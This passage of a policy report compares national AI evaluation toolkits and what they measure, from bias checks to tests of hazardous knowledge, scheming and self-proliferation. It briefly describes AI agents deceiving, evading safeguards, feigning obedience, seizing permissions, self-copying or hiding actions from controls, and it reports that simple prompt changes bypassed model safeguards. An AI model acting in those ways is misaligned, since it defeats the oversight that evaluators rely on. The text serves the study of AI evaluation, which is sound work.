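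The gap in knowledge is even wider than the raw scores suggest. If each question has four options, a model that knows nothing will get about 25% by guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

X's score of 0.85 gives k = 0.80, while Y's score of 0.30 gives k of about 0.07, which indicates almost no knowledge.

X answers 2 of the 100 dangerous requests, and Y answers 30. If the exam is a fair guide, 80% of X's answers and 7% of Y's would be useful, which comes to 1.6 useful answers from X and about 2 from Y. With their safeguards working, the two models are about equally dangerous, despite their very different refusal rates.

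If somebody removes the safeguards and each model answers every request, X gives about 80 useful answers and Y about 7. Models do lose their safeguards. IMDA warns that fine-tuning (training a model further on new examples) can erode them, and companies fine-tune models for innocent reasons. These figures are crude because they assume that exam knowledge turns directly into practical help and that a model is equally likely to answer requests it can handle and requests it can't. The ranking would hold even with a fair amount of error in both assumptions.

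A high refusal rate also protects less against someone who keeps trying. If X answers 2% of attempts and each new wording is an independent try, someone who tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. In practice the tries are not independent. A model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse a close paraphrase, while a clever disguise may work nearly every time.

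Pass marks based on refusals would not detect the difference in knowledge, because they don't take into account exam scores such as X's 85%. IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which by default requires 95% of an application's responses to be safe. If all the tests resembled these weapons requests, X would pass and Y would fail. Under the Starter Kit's hard gate, both would fail because each answered at least one request.

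A company about to release a chatbot may well be right to measure refusals, since its customers will use the model with the safeguards on. A government deciding how closely to guard a new model also needs the exam. Inspect users can fill in both rows of the table, with StrongREJECT or a similar test for the first and WMDP for the second, but Moonshot users can fill in only the first unless they supply their own exam.

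Refusals can also make the results of a capability test misleading. A model that declines to answer half the questions loses those marks and looks less knowledgeable than it is. To measure what a model can do, testers have to count refusals separately, find prompts that the model will answer, or get a version without safeguards from the developer. A company that runs WMDP on a model with strong safeguards and gets a low score could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

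### What a count of tests leaves out

Percentages calculated from the two catalogues would not mean much, because one benchmark can account for several entries. Moonshot's 50 BBQ entries are one family of questions split up by language, social group and version. Inspect's registry lists SWE-bench Verified, GAIA and StrongREJECT twice each, because both hosts have a copy, and it has four entries for variants of the coding benchmark FeatureBench.

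The size of the tests varies even more. BBQ, which tests for bias, has 58,492 questions in Inspect's registry, about 16 times as many as WMDP, while the self-proliferation set, which tests whether models can copy themselves, has ten tasks. These counts don't show how thoroughly Inspect covers each risk, because one of those ten tasks can reveal more than thousands of quiz questions. Such a task also takes far more work to build.

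A test can also stay in a catalogue after it has stopped being useful. Both toolkits include GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that nearly every current model solves. The test is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Some of the older hacking challenges are probably saturated too. A saturated test of a dangerous capability still shows that models have the skill it was built to detect, but it doesn't show how much more they can do.

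Publishing a test can make its scores a less reliable measure of a model. Once the questions and answers are on the internet, developers may train on them by accident, and a model can then score well from memory. A developer could also teach a model to fail the published questions while it keeps the rest of its knowledge.

A listing also doesn't show that anybody runs the test. A company can install Inspect and run the bias tests without running the ones for scheming. The OECD's catalogue has a space for examples of Moonshot in use, which is empty, though that may only mean that nobody has filled it in. UK AISI reports how many questions each test contains but not how many organisations have used it.

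Finally, the registry leaves out the tests that the British institute keeps confidential, so the institute can test for these dangers more thoroughly than the registry suggests.

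## What other national toolkits cover and what reviews have found

Two toolkits, one with the gap and one without, are too few to show how common the gap is. Canada, the United States and Japan have also built tools for checking AI systems. Canada has a questionnaire for government departments, the United States has a software platform for experiments, and Japan has a written guide and a program that implements it.

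| Toolkit | Form | Users | What it covers | Closest item to deception, autonomy or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Compulsory questionnaire | Federal departments | Effects of automated decisions on people, bias, data, privacy | Whether criminals might exploit the system |
| United States: Dioptra | Software | Developers, buyers, outside testers | How well models withstand attacks | None in NIST's description |
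| Japan: Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety | Guide with example checks | Companies that develop or provide AI | Ten topics, from harmful output to data quality, plus control of agents | Refusing weapons and hacking requests; monitoring and stopping agents |
| Japan: AI Safety Evaluation Environment | Software | The same companies | Tests based on the guide | Control of harmful output |

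### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's tool is compulsory, unlike the toolkits from Singapore and Britain. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page (last updated May 2026), a federal department that automates an administrative decision must fill in the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live. The department then publishes the final results.

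The 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, including 107 for questions about the data the system uses and the effects of its decisions. Another 41 questions, about what the department is doing to reduce the risks, are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points can take 15% off its risk score. The final score places the project in one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement.

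Suppose a system for handling benefit claims scores 90 points for risk. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III ("high impact"). If the department has 62 points for mitigation, just over the 80% mark, the system's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. With 61 points it stays in Level III. One point for consultation or record-keeping can therefore change how much scrutiny the system gets. The tool also requires a department that doesn't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. On a mitigation question the department loses credit, but on a risk question this makes a poorly understood system look safer.

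The questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) cover bias thoroughly. Departments report whether their training data represent the people they serve, whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic, and whether they have compared the system's performance across groups such as race, age and gender.

The risk questions don't cover deception by the system. The closest question to misuse is whether malicious actors might target the system, with fraud as the example, which concerns attacks on the department rather than harm done with the model's help. "Autonomy" refers to the autonomy of the people affected by a decision. Departments also state whether the system makes the decision itself or supports an officer, but this describes the system's role rather than its capability, since even a simple program can have full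 authority to refuse a permit. "Generative" is used in an older statistical sense, and the examples are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, which are classification methods.

These omissions hardly matter for a program that sorts benefit claims. But a department that gave an agent access to its claims database and email would fill in the same form. The department would have to state that the agent connects to other IT systems and that somebody controls access to the agent. None of the risk questions would lead the department to find out what the agent could do with the database and email.

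### Dioptra in the United States

The American standards agency NIST built Dioptra to run reproducible experiments on AI models. Dioptra's *Motivation* page says that people have to trust models whose workings they can't see, and that these models would ideally be transparent, explainable, secure and free from statistical bias. NIST expects developers to use Dioptra on their own models, buyers to use it before acquiring a model, and third parties to use it for independent assessments.

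NIST's main example is attacks on predictive models, such as image classifiers. An evasion attack changes the input to make the model's prediction wrong, for instance by placing a printed colourful patch in the camera's view. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the model learns something false. A privacy attack extracts details of the training data or of the model itself. Researchers have invented many attacks and defences, and a defence that works in one setting may fail in another. Ten attacks, ten defences, five kinds of model and four datasets make 2,000 combinations, and Dioptra helps researchers test them and keep track of the results.

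All these attacks target the model, so they don't test whether it can hack other systems. Researchers could in principle add such a test, because Dioptra's modular design lets them swap in their own datasets, models and evaluations. As with AI Verify, they would have to supply nearly everything themselves. Inspect's registry, by contrast, includes hacking tests that are ready to run. NIST does test for dangerous capabilities, but it does so through CAISI, the American safety institute it houses, and not through Dioptra.

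### Japan's guide and its checks on agents

Japan comes closest to being a second exception. The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) first published its evaluation guide in September 2024 and revised it in July 2026 because companies had begun to use agents widely. *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026), a set of slides on the new version, lists Moonshot and Inspect among the tools the institute's staff studied. The staff also used the Singaporean catalogue of evaluations that has "extreme risks" as a category, so they knew about tests for these dangers.

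The guide still leaves most of them out, partly because of its scope. AISI Japan limits it mainly to effects on the system's users and on the networks, databases and services the system can reach. For agents, the guide also covers indirect effects "as appropriate". The slides put harm to other people and to society out of scope. This excludes the typical victim of misuse, such as someone poisoned by a person who had a chatbot's help, because the victim was probably not a user of the system.

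The guide first covers misuse under harmful output. Companies check whether the system withholds or refuses information that someone could use for cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also check whether it refuses to write or run harmful code, and whether their data contain material useful to attackers. The information and code checks are refusal tests, so a model with no relevant knowledge would also pass. Companies also check whether the system steers users into choices that harm them. This is close to a propensity test for manipulation, although the guide doesn't provide scenarios or a scoring rule.

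The new material on agents is more unusual. To prepare it, AISI Japan's staff extracted more than 200 descriptions of risk from 34 documents. The resulting tables include agents that deliberately give false answers, get around their safeguards, take over permissions they were never given, pretend to be obedient to escape a safety mechanism, or copy themselves until nobody can control the number of copies. Inspect's scheming and self-proliferation tests address much the same dangers, but here they appear in a guide for ordinary companies.

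The checks that follow cover control of the agent rather than its abilities. Companies confirm that the agent has only the permissions it needs, that they can detect tampering with its memory or drift from its original goal, and that a person can step in and stop it. None of the checks involves testing whether the agent could copy itself. The guide files deceptive answers under explainability. The relevant checks are whether the company can detect a change of goal or invented information during a long task, and whether it can obtain the agent's written reasoning. AISI Japan notes an argument that companies shouldn't store this reasoning at all, for safety reasons, and suggests encrypting it and opening it only when something has gone wrong.

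For these checks, AISI Japan recommends reviewing design documents and then running the agent in a realistic test environment, attacking it with hidden instructions, and trying the stop mechanism. These checks may be more useful than a self-proliferation test for a company with an agent that books travel, because the company can change the agent's permissions but usually can't change the underlying model. AISI Japan argues that testing before release can't fully predict how an agent will behave.

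But tests of control depend on assumptions about what the agent can do. Suppose the travel company starts a large purchase on the test system, sees the alarm go off and stops the agent. This shows that its controls work on an agent that doesn't try to avoid them. Whether they would work on an agent that hides its purchases depends on how well it can hide them, and to measure that the company would need something like the stealth tests in Inspect's registry. The guide mentions the risk of evasion but gives no way to measure it.

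Japan's software is less advanced than its guide. The institute released the program as free software in September 2025, according to AISI Japan's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). A task force of companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft, discussed how to improve it, and member companies tried it out and reported problems. The task force lists support for agents and clear thresholds for judging results among the matters still to address.

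The task force also listed 17 development issues for the program, including faster processing, a better interface, datasets for particular industries, and coverage of Japanese concerns such as public morality. None is specifically about testing for dangerous capabilities, though "sufficient coverage" is vague enough to include it. The companies had more immediate problems, such as justifying spending on safety when they couldn't calculate the return. They and the experts the task force interviewed also wanted results that could serve as evidence of due diligence. For that, a company needs a test that fits its own product and that a court would recognise. A test of the underlying model's hacking ability is unlikely to meet either requirement.

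### Are the everyday faults measured well?

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, found problems even in how governments measure bias and explainability, which they might reasonably concentrate on instead of dangerous capabilities. Its report *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed AI governance tools from around the world, including guidance and scoring systems as well as software. According to VentureBeat, the report examined 18 tools used by governments and multilateral organisations and found that 38% (about seven) contained "faulty fixes". Some of these fixes lacked the quality checks normal for software, and others relied on methods "shown to be unsuitable" outside their intended setting. Some of the fixes had been developed or promoted by Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems being tested.

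The 38% is the share of tools that include a faulty fix, not the share of measurements that are wrong. The sample has only 18 tools, so one tool changes the figure by more than five percentage points. The individual criticisms are more informative than the percentage.

Disparate impact is the term in American law for a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than another. In a review of Canada's questionnaire, the World Privacy Forum (2024) said it was flawed to simplify such legal concepts and strip them of context in order to remove bias from AI systems. In court, unequal rates are only the start of a case. An employer can defend a strength test for firefighters by showing that the job requires strength, and the other side can propose a fairer way to test for it. A program that divides one group's approval rate by another's takes neither argument into account.

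The best-known shortcut is the four-fifths rule, under which American employment regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) list the rule, SHAP and a similar explanation method called LIME as examples of very concrete guidance. They report concerns that such tools are too narrow and may not serve the ethical principles behind them.

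Even the rule's arithmetic can be misleading. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the ratio is 0.92 and the lender passes easily. Yet it rejects 2% of A and 10% of B, so people in B are five times as likely to be turned away. When there are few applicants, a single decision can also change the result. If each group has ten applicants and the lender approves five from A, it passes with four approvals from B and fails with three. AI Verify avoids part of this problem because it sets no pass mark, but a company in Singapore could easily mistake the toolkit's "disparate impact" figure for a legal finding.

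Explanation methods such as SHAP have a different weakness. Suppose everyone in one postcode went to the same school and nobody else did. One lending model rejects applicants from that postcode and another rejects applicants from that school, so both reject the same people. If SHAP fills in missing features from background data without accounting for how they relate to the known features, as AI Verify's version does, its chart shows a large contribution from postcode for the first model and none for the second. The second chart correctly shows that the model doesn't use postcode, but a lender that saw only that chart might wrongly conclude that where applicants live doesn't affect their chances.

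Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, drew a broader lesson from the World Privacy Forum's work, that organisations don't always choose methods that suit their own country's rules or their own use of AI. The World Privacy Forum also warned NIST that incomplete or ineffective tools can create false confidence. That applies to missing tests as much as to bad measurements, since a company with good scores for fairness and robustness may not notice that the results don't cover what its agent can do.

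These criticisms weaken the idea that toolkits cover bias and explainability because those subjects are easy to measure. It is easy to put a number on them, but that doesn't mean the number measures them well. The criticisms don't show that governments should have measured dangerous capabilities instead, since those tests also have faults and a bad fairness metric is a reason to find a better one.

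### How much evidence is there that tools work?

Kuehnert and colleagues looked at a much larger set of tools and checked whether anybody had tried them out. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for combinations of terms such as "responsible AI", "auditing" and "risk management", and took the top 100 results for each combination. They had 1,313 papers after removing duplicates, and 416 after dropping those on other subjects, such as the use of AI in financial auditing. From these they selected 226 tools with concrete instructions and an identifiable user or stage of work. To test their categories, two of the researchers labelled a subset separately. They agreed well, scoring 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for users, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

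Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether the tools worked or whether people could use them, and even a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Most of the tools were for designers and developers who collect data and build models, and few were for managers, end users or the people an AI system affects.

This review provides little information about national toolkits in particular, because it covers only works in English and leaves out those meant for governments and policymakers. It also can't show how rare dangerous-capability tests are. None of the listed search terms refers to hacking, weapons or deception, and the researchers excluded tools they considered too specific, such as those for one type of model at one stage. The review would probably have missed hacking tests even if many existed.

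An older study, *Seeing Like a Toolkit* by Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), has the same limitation. In May and June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, they searched for phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit" and "AI fairness toolkit". They found 57 candidates and chose 27 to read closely, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. Because they had searched for fairness by name, its prominence in the sample doesn't show how common it was in toolkits generally.

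Their main finding was that the toolkits' makers described ethics as a social problem that needs many kinds of people, but mostly supplied technical tasks for an individual engineer. The toolkits gave little help with office politics, such as what an engineer should do when a manager wants to release the product anyway. Wong and colleagues also draw on earlier scholarship warning that a toolkit can suggest it contains everything needed to solve a problem. The same objection applies to national toolkits. For a bias test, a toolkit can supply nearly everything except the company's own data. But a serious test of whether a model can help with weapons also requires specialists, whom a toolkit can't supply.

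All three reviews mainly examine what toolmakers have written, which is a limited guide to how useful a tool is in practice. An experienced team may get good results from a crude checklist by using it to start an argument, and a well-designed program may go unused. Wong and colleagues wanted toolkits that people used, but could not confirm adoption, so they relied on signs such as search rankings and contributions to the code. Reviewers also can't tell from reading whether a bad score ever stopped a release, which is probably what a government most wants to know.

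A few researchers have studied tools in use. Wong and colleagues cite one team that watched machine-learning practitioners work through simulated ethics problems with various toolkits, and another that studied how practitioners use them in their jobs. *What We Learn When We Put AI Governance Tools to Use*, an episode of the World Privacy Forum's podcast Privacy on the Ground, introduces a later paper in which Kaye examined real cases from Canada, Chile and Singapore. Canada is a promising place for more of this work because its departments must publish their completed questionnaires. A researcher can read what officials answered about a particular system and then look for complaints, audits or court cases about its decisions.

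## Why bias and explainability came first

Governments seldom explain why they leave something out of a toolkit, so the reasons have to be inferred from officials' stated aims and checked against what they built. Four explanations fit at least part of the record. First, the principles behind the toolkits date from 2019, when AI mostly meant systems that score and sort. Second, free software for measuring bias already existed. Third, most toolkit users can fix a product but not the model inside it. Fourth, governments wanted to build trust and ease trade, which favours results that companies are happy to show their customers.

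### Principles for systems that decide

In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The Recommendation originally defined an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which describes a loan model or a program that ranks job applicants. The OECD also wanted people harmed by a system to be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. A rejected borrower needs that information, and a SHAP chart is an attempt to supply some of it. The principle is of little use to someone poisoned by a criminal who had a chatbot's help, because no system made a decision about the victim.

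In November 2023 the OECD added "content" to its definition of an AI system to cover generative AI. In May 2024 it added intentional misuse to its AI principles, and said that people should be able to override or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. AI Verify came out in 2022, before either change. Its makers acknowledged the influence of the older text in *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's website that describes the framework as aligned with principles from the EU and the OECD.

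However, the 2019 text didn't rule out tests of dangerous capabilities. It already included a clause that systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk under "foreseeable use or misuse", which a government that wanted misuse tests could have cited.

The EU left out the more distant dangers partly by choice. In December 2018, the European Commission's expert group on AI (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, which included a passage on longer-term concerns. One was that an AI able to improve itself without supervision might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The group acknowledged that the passage was "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for comments. The final guidelines, summarised in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), set seven requirements, including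 human oversight, robustness, transparency and fairness.

Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta wrote that only a footnote remained, although a short paragraph also survived. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had worked on the passage, complained in a newspaper article quoted by Haggstrom (2019) that the substance on long-term risks had been "destroyed".

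Klöver and Fanta count half of the group's 52 members as industry representatives and describe how industry members got the term "red lines" removed from the text. But the two people they name as objecting to the long-term passage were academics. The passage would also have been little help to toolkit builders. The draft called these dangers speculative and said the one about self-improvement did not apply to current systems, so there was nothing to test.

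Timing therefore explains AI Verify well but Moonshot poorly, since Singapore released Moonshot in the same month that the OECD added intentional misuse, and half a year after the first safety institutes appeared. The older principles still had some influence. When Singapore launched the AI Verify Foundation in 2023, Human Resources Online reported that principles such as fairness and explainability would "continue to apply to generative AI", and that the foundation would widen its tests as the science developed.

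### A proposal from 2021

Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic had described the wider task before AI Verify existed. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they track inflation or road traffic. Officials would check deployed systems for robustness, bias and "dual use" capabilities, which can serve both good and harmful ends. They would also watch for AI that could attack or defend software on its own. If research on cyber-offence surged, a government might spend more on defence, and progress towards more autonomous systems would prompt new forms of oversight.

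Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was public some months before Singapore released AI Verify, but it was still far from a capability test. To monitor cyber-offence, officials would mainly study published research and open-source code, along with some classified data, rather than test a model on a practice network. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to have more access to a company's systems than ordinary customers get. The first of their eight suggested pilot projects was to find out whom AI datasets fail to represent, and none of the eight would measure whether a model can hack or deceive.

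Their detailed example is also about bias and draws on existing methods. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial image-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and published 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis, but nobody had done anything comparable for hacking by AI.

### Tests that already existed

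Companies were building fairness software too. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presented IBM's free package for detecting bias in models of the kind used in mortgage lending, hiring and prison sentencing. By 2022 the package offered more than 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022).

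IMDA therefore had to develop little itself. AI Verify combines SHAP, Fairlearn, IBM's libraries for fairness and robustness, and a Salesforce library for explainability, according to the law blog Data Protection Report. Five of the toolkit's eight original principles (safety, transparency, reproducibility, accountability and human oversight) had only process checks, according to the OECD article.

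The availability of ready-made libraries can explain why AI Verify got software for testing fairness but not safety, whereas the 2019 principles can't, since they included both. Fairness and explainability tests are also easy to copy, and companies can run them without a biologist or a hacker. Singapore's competition regulator, CCCS, has its own toolkit. CCCS's *Fact Sheet* lists two technical tests in it, fairness and explainability, for the same kinds of model that AI Verify accepts.

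A weakness of this explanation is that somebody first had to make bias measurable. Whittlestone and Clark point out that Gender Shades built on a dataset and method NIST had developed earlier. They argued that governments should help create measures where no usable ones exist. Britain began doing this for dangerous capabilities in 2023, which suggests that the lack of tests in 2022 partly reflected what governments had chosen to fund.

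A lack of tests also cannot fully explain Moonshot's limited coverage of dangerous capabilities. WMDP, the multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, came out in March 2024, two months before Moonshot's release. That left little time to add it, but it was still missing from Moonshot's catalogue in November 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the science of AI testing as "nascent", and the Network has since warned that automated scoring favours what machines can score.

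### What the user can change

Moonshot is meant partly for deployers, which are companies that put AI applications into use, often on top of another company's model. According to a leaflet from the AI Verify Foundation, deployers ask which model best suits their goals and how to make sure their application is accurate and safe.

When the airline's chatbot invents refund rules, the airline can rewrite its instructions, give it the correct policy or add a filter. If the underlying model can explain how to make nerve gas, the airline can't remove that ability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a useful rule from the French evaluation institute, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change the next step. By that rule, the airline should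 test the chatbot's refund answers and skip tests of chemical weapons knowledge.

The airline's one relevant decision is whose model to buy. It could in theory choose another supplier if a model scored very high for hazardous knowledge, but the models with the most knowledge of dangerous chemistry tend to be the most capable in general, and the airline probably wants a capable one.

AI Verify needs a different explanation. A lender using it uploads the model file itself, and can often retrain the model or drop postcode from its inputs. The lender doesn't need a hacking test because a loan-scoring model can't hack. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information named ten companies that had tried the toolkit or commented on it before the launch, including two banks, an airline, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Some of these companies had large models of their own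 to test.

Britain provides stronger evidence, because its government has written for both kinds of user. It built Inspect for people who evaluate models. More than a year later, it published a testing framework for teams that use AI in government, described in CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government?* (2025). The qualities those teams should consider include fairness, explainability and robustness, along with autonomy and "evolution". British officials already knew how to test a model for hacking skill by then, so the difference in users, rather than timing or ignorance, explains the familiar list. NIST, which houses both Dioptra and CAISI, has a similar split.

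### Trust and trade

Officials were open about AI Verify's purpose. The OECD article lists three objectives: helping businesses earn their stakeholders' trust, making it easier to sell AI products in several markets, and contributing to international standards. The 2019 OECD text had used similar language, with the aim of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

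The companies that tried AI Verify saw it similarly. In comments IMDA collected for the launch, the technology firm NCS said it expected the toolkit to build trust among its clients, and Standard Chartered welcomed "integration with other jurisdictions". Singapore later mapped the checklist onto ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The web page for the *AI Verify Testing Framework* quotes the chair of the responsible standards committee as saying that the mapping supports "global harmonisation".

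A voluntary toolkit with these aims needs tests that companies will want to run and show to others. If the lender finds a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups and adjusts its model to cut the gap to three, it can show customers and regulators the improvement. A company that reports that its chatbot scored 85% on a test of hazardous knowledge has no such improvement to show, and it also tells criminals that the chatbot may be worth attacking.

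It is reasonable to infer that governments' interest in trust and trade kept some tests out of the toolkits, but the launch documents don't say so. Other toolkits also count against the inference. Canada's questionnaire is compulsory and isn't meant to help anyone sell AI abroad, yet it covers bias thoroughly and omits deception. Inspect is voluntary and includes the dangerous capabilities. There is strong evidence that governments wanted trust and trade, but the evidence that this kept particular tests out is the weakest of the four. The same aim could lead governments to add the tests if foreign buyers started asking for them.

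### The case for dividing the work

The current arrangement may be sensible whatever its origins. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates evaluations of a model's outputs from evaluations of its real-world effects, such as those on users' behaviour. On this view, institutes should look for dangerous capabilities in models, and deployers should check that their own products work. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British institute's part of this work as measuring capabilities "that may pose risks".

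Much of the argument is about saving effort. Suppose 500 companies build products on one model, and a serious test of whether the model can help with weapons takes ten specialists a month. If every company ran the test, they would spend 5,000 specialist-months answering the same question. One institute could answer it for all of them in ten specialist-months. But no institute could check the refund rules, medical summaries and legal advice that those 500 products generate.

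Singapore sees applications as the neglected half of AI testing and has acted on that view. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the foundation matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms so that they could learn from testing real products.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the fullest account of what such testing involves. It describes how fabrication takes different forms in different settings. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, and a customer service chatbot may make up a refund policy. An agent may process the wrong refund or say that it has done something it hasn't. High scores on public leaderboards don't show that a product will avoid these errors once it has a company's own data, filters and tools.

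The institute therefore wants testers to use the system as a user would, with the same tools, memory and safeguards, but cut off from live services. They should test a medical records tool on summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, not multiple-choice questions. If an agent has a fixed procedure, testers can check whether it used its tools in the right order. An agent with more freedom may reach the goal in a different way, so testers should instead check intermediate results, such as whether it updated the right file.

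Singapore AISI also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done. This would catch an agent that reports a refund that never went through. Any company with good logs can run this check, and it is closer to a deception test than anything in Moonshot's catalogue, though it can't show whether the agent was deceptive or just mistaken.

The division of labour can't be the original reason for AI Verify's contents, because the toolkit came out more than a year before the first safety institute. That division is a much better argument for leaving weapons tests out of a deployer's toolkit today.

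### Risks that deployers add

The arrangement works only if the institute has tested something close to what the deployer releases. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make that less likely. A company can train such a model further, remove its safeguards and build a product on the result. Institutes examine only a few of the most capable models and may never see the altered version.

The loss of safeguards is the easier half of this problem, because an institute can download an open-weight model, remove the safeguards itself and measure what the model can do without them. New skills are harder to anticipate. If a security company trains an open-weight model on records of thousands of successful break-ins, the result may be much better at hacking than the model the institute tested. Unlike the airline, this company controls the model and employs people who understand hacking, so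 it could run the tests in Inspect's registry and act on the results. A criminal could train the same model but is unlikely to run a voluntary toolkit, so better toolkits offer little protection in that case.

Agents raise the problem even when nobody alters the model. Singapore AISI accepts that a system can fail in more ways as it becomes more autonomous. An agent may take unauthorised actions or gain more access than it should have, and its tools may break or return faulty data.

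The deployer's additions can also make an agent more capable. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps in a row, any failure ends the task, and it succeeds at each step 90% of the time. It will finish about 12% of its tasks (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If the deployer adds software that lets the agent check its work, and this raises success at each step to 98%, the agent will finish about 67% (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). An institute's report on the model alone would still be accurate, but it would badly underestimate the product's autonomy. Real agents can recover from some errors, and their mistakes tend to cluster, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

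Independent testers could help, and the AI Verify Foundation now accredits firms that test AI. But according to its FAQ, the accreditation assessment does not cover risks from "integration with third-party systems", and agents depend heavily on such integration.

The objection is much stronger for autonomy and deception than for hazardous knowledge. A model's knowledge of nerve gas barely depends on who deploys it, so an airline that rents the model has little reason to repeat an institute's test. How long an agent can work alone, and whether its supervisors would notice a false report, depend on the tools, permissions and logs that the deployer chose. Often only the deployer, or a tester it hires, can examine that combination before release. By following Singapore AISI's advice, such a company would learn how its agent behaves in realistic use and when users try to trick it. To learn the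 most the agent could do with its permissions, the company would also need to test the finished system's capabilities.

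## What institute tests of misuse and autonomy found

A company that wanted to find the limits of what its agent could do would have to repeat work that government institutes have been doing since late 2023. Most of the published results come from Britain's institute, AISI, which had studied more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. The results show what the models can do and how much work the tests take.

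### The first British tests

One of the earliest tests was a set of 101 microbiology questions. The UK AI Safety Institute, which then had about two dozen researchers, reported in February 2024 that accuracy across a series of language models had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. That rise was far too large to be chance, but a score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how a biologist would do on the same questions, or how many a novice could answer with a search engine.

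The institute also worked with a company, Faculty AI, to test models' safeguards. Basic changes to the prompt were enough to immediately get help with a task that could serve good or harmful ends. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled people could carry them out. In some cases the safeguards didn't respond to a harmful request at all.

Later that year UK AISI described a plan with three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff spend another week or two writing prompts by hand, devising new attacks and bringing in some outside experts. The third tier, with full red-teaming and sometimes trials with human participants, can take several weeks. The first tier is the weak point, because testing stops if it finds nothing. If the automated tests missed one dangerous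 model in five, that model would never reach the later tiers. The institute said it didn't yet know how often the automated tests would miss a dangerous model.

The institute's staff do much of the work before anybody has access to the model. They write and review the experiments and a draft of the report early, because a company may be only weeks from releasing its product. They also use one set of tasks to find the best prompts and tools, and a separate set for the test itself. Otherwise they could tune the model to the test and overestimate its ability.

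### From exam questions to laboratory work

AISI's chemistry and biology tests range from written questions to tasks that people carry out in a laboratory. Tests closer to laboratory work provide more information about real misuse but take more resources to run.

The most basic tests are two private sets of more than 280 questions each, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described in December 2025. The questions cover subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. They are open-ended, so a model can't score by guessing. Experts write a marking guide for each question, a language model marks the answers, and staff check its marks against those of human experts.

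People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on chemistry. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% lower than the biologists (roughly 23%). They overtook the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored about 60% higher (roughly 61%). Having expert scores for comparison makes this result much easier to interpret than the 60% from the microbiology exam. However, the questions still test knowledge, and they covered a wide field that each expert probably knew only partly well.

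The next test is a longer written task in which the model produces a protocol, meaning step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two grading models score it from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential part is missing. AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024. Its staff then had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check the scores, because a grading model might reward instructions that merely read well.

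Giving advice on failed experiments is a separate skill, and it was the one that worried the institute in its early research. On written troubleshooting questions in biology, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. A harder version includes photographs that a beginner might send to a more experienced colleague, such as a contaminated dish or an instrument reading. Models began to outscore experts on this version in mid-2025. The institute also found that models with web access could look up DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble a complete design in the right order. Those tests covered models released up to October 2025, so newer models may do better.

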